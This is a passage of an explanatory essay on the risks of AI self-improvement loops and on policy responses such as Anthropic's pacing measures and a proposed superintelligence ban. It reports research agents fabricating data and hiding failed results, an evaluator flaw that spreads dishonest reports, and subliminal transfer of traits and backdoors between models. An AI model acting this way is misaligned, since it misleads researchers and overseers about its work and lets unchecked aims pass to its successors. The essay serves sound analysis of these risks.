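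One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. Patel partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they are weak at learning. But experience with public models is limited evidence about AI companies, which have stronger models internally and can use far more compute on each task. It is better evidence of how quickly AI will change other kinds of work.

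Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a debate between Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey on returns to research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, both thought that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that either one was high enough to require a serious plan.

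## The risks of a loop that starts from a language model

The risks to guard against depend on how the loop works. In the older scenario, a program secretly rewrites its own source code and becomes far more capable before its programmers notice. A loop that starts from a language model would be easier to notice, because each new set of weights needs a training run, but it would be harder to tell how the successor had changed.

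### Easier to see, harder to inspect

Training a leading model occupies a large computing cluster for a long time and costs a great deal of money. A model could hardly do this without the company's staff noticing, and they could stop the run. Changing a harness costs much less: the full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. A small team could therefore run a similar loop without attracting attention, though the frozen model would probably limit how much the system improved.

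People outside a company may also be unable to detect a training run that is obvious to those inside it. Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", partly because the computers they need have many other uses.

The seed also starts with much human knowledge, including knowledge of what people value, and post-training gives it norms such as honesty. The designers of a program built from scratch would have to supply all of this themselves.

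A successor may not keep those norms, however. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that each rewrite served a goal written as a formula, but a language model has no such formula to pass on. Its successor's aims depend on the data and rewards in a new training run. They may therefore differ from the aims of the model that organised the run or from what the developers wanted, and nobody can tell whether they do by reading the weights.

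People also review a shrinking share of the work. In September, Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. If each engineer produces eight times as much code, as has happened at Anthropic, and people still read the same amount, the share they read falls to an eighth of what it was.

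### A flaw in the evaluator

A small error in what the evaluator rewards could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a model hides a failure in 1% of its research reports. The evaluator accepts 60% of the honest reports but 90% of the dishonest ones, because a hidden failure looks like a success. If the model's successor trains on the accepted reports and writes similar ones, each round multiplies the ratio of dishonest to honest reports by 1.5.

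| Rounds of training | Reports that hide a failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 97% |

Someone who checked 100 reports at the start would have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. By the time the behaviour was common, the same models might be running the safety tests on their successors, and developers could approve a model they would otherwise have stopped. The example assumes that each successor copies the accepted reports exactly and that nobody corrects the evaluator, so it shows how the error could grow but not how fast it would grow in practice.

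Anthropic similarly describes how misalignment, rare in today's models, could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Few published systems are closed loops that also change their own evaluators, but Chen and colleagues think the stakes are highest in these, because there would be no fixed standard for detecting the drift.

Research agents sometimes hide failures. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so the right response was to admit it. Human annotators checked each report against the record of what the agent had done. The work was unreliable in 34.2% of the 231 runs. This included outright misconduct in 15.6% of runs and work that was unsound but not dishonest in the other 18.6%.

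In one task, the data file contained column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. All seven models that Yang and colleagues tested invented data when it was missing, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. When the researchers took out the instructions that pressured the models to finish, the share of cases in which models invented data without disclosing it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data just as often.

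None of the models tuned on the test set or reported only flattering measures in the tasks that tempted them to. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the explicit rules of data science better than they have learned to stop when evidence is missing. Cases of misconduct ranged from one for Claude to 12 for Kimi.

Every task was a trap, so the rate in ordinary research would probably not be 34.2%. The models date from early 2026, and they worked in a simple harness with no reviewer. Invented results would still be a serious problem for a self-improvement loop, which might treat them as measurements. A loop can avoid some of these errors by taking its numbers directly from the program that ran the experiment instead of from the agent's report.

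### Traits that pass through training data

A model could also pass on an unwanted trait through data that looks harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues that first showed this. The experiments had four steps:

1. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example.
2. The teacher continued sequences of random numbers, and a filter discarded any output that contained anything else.
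3. A "student" model, which never saw the instruction, trained on the remaining numbers.
4. The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in a smaller Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that the teacher and student must share a base model for the effect to occur.

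A network with two weights can show why this condition might matter. Let the output be w1·x1 + w2·x2, with both weights starting at 0.5. Training gives the teacher a trait by raising w1 to 0.9, which raises its output on the "trait" input (1, 0) from 0.5 to 0.9. On an unrelated input, (1, 1), the teacher gives 1.4 and a student with the original weights gives 1.0. One training step towards 1.4, with a step size of 0.1, raises both of the student's weights to 0.54. The student's output on the trait input therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.54, closer to the teacher's 0.9, although that input was not in the student's training data.

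A student that starts with weights of 0.2 and 1.4 gives 1.6 on the unrelated input. Training it on the same data, with a target of 1.4, lowers both weights and moves the student away from the trait, as its response to the trait input falls from 0.2 to 0.18.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

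Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the typical increase in those students' preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
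|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far weaker without it. Experiments with larger models have found no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

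A student model can pick up abilities from a teacher's answers in the same way that it picks up a harmless trait such as a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student built from the same base model was trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 points from about 27%, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. The teacher's accuracy was 97.6%. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing. The paper also reports that backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, can pass to a student in this way.

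Filtering the data may not be enough, because transfer can occur through sequences in which a person would find nothing to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's output with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. In the Pythia models, this still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer.

How much this matters depends on how the loop makes successors. Self-play and many other forms of self-training keep the same base model, so they meet the condition. Pre-training a new model from fresh random weights mostly breaks the link, though Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

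The danger would arise if a model that tends to evade oversight wrote or graded its successor's training data. The filter would miss the tendency, and the successor would acquire it and then prepare the data for the next round. No one has shown this happening over many generations. In the letter-counting experiment the student ended up well below its teacher, and a trait that weakens each generation would die out unless something else reinforced it, as an evaluator with the kind of flaw described above could.

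Detection has also improved somewhat. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to use the weights added by fine-tuning to identify the trait a model acquired, without access to the training data. A company could use this method to compare a fine-tuned successor with its parent, though it does not solve the general problem of reading a model's aims.

### When safety work falls behind

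Even with a good evaluator and clean data, a loop could produce models faster than developers can test them. Suppose developers need four months to test a new model thoroughly and fix the problems they find. That is manageable if a new model arrives once a year, but if the loop produces one every two months, two successors will already exist by the time they finish, and the first model may have helped train both. After enough rounds, developers would be relying on inadequately tested models to build and check more capable ones.

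AI may also speed up safety work less than other research. If AI makes 80% of capability research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, capability research overall becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up only 40% of safety work by the same factor, safety work overall becomes about 1.6 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but safety work probably depends more on judgements that no program can score.

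In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, because the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

### Using the loop for alignment research

The usual reply is that the loop could also speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one alignment problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic suggests that models with good enough aims and research taste might find solutions people have not found, or might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't find any.

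This seems right for safety problems that have a reliable score. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and nobody has a score for whether a much more capable model will behave well once it no longer needs human approval. Developers would also rely on research agents to report bad news about models much like themselves. And if AI sped up safety and capability research equally, governments and the public would still have less time to respond.

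In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans to use AI for safety research "nebulous". Lifland does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

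The disagreement is partly about what companies use AI labour for first. That labour is more likely to reduce the risk if they start with safety. There are signs of this at Anthropic, which is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to Roger Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

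### Thresholds, targets and delays

Anthropic has a formal threshold for acceleration caused by AI, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. The company must see or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of research rather than, say, more compute.

Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, given METR's estimate that progress at the company has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be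 true because the threshold measures how fast research is going, not how dangerous a particular model is.

OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 in the September report that announced the automated research intern. A company that reached that target would very probably cross a threshold like Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the decision. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

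A second measure acts directly on the loop. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models, though it could still use it for safety research. The wait could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

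Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of the proposed legal length would total 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue capability research during each wait. The 14-day rule is therefore mostly useful as a trial of a mechanism that a law could later strengthen.

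### Proposals for a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would outlaw artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

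Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The summary describes a ban on a level of ability and does not mention self-improvement. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. If that ban defined recursive self-improvement as any use of AI to develop AI, it would cover every company whose models help write its training code. But a ban on only fully autonomous development would not affect Anthropic's current research, because people there still choose the direction.

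A national ban would also not bind developers in other countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement to pause would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, and inspectors would need a way to detect training runs that a country or company tried to hide.
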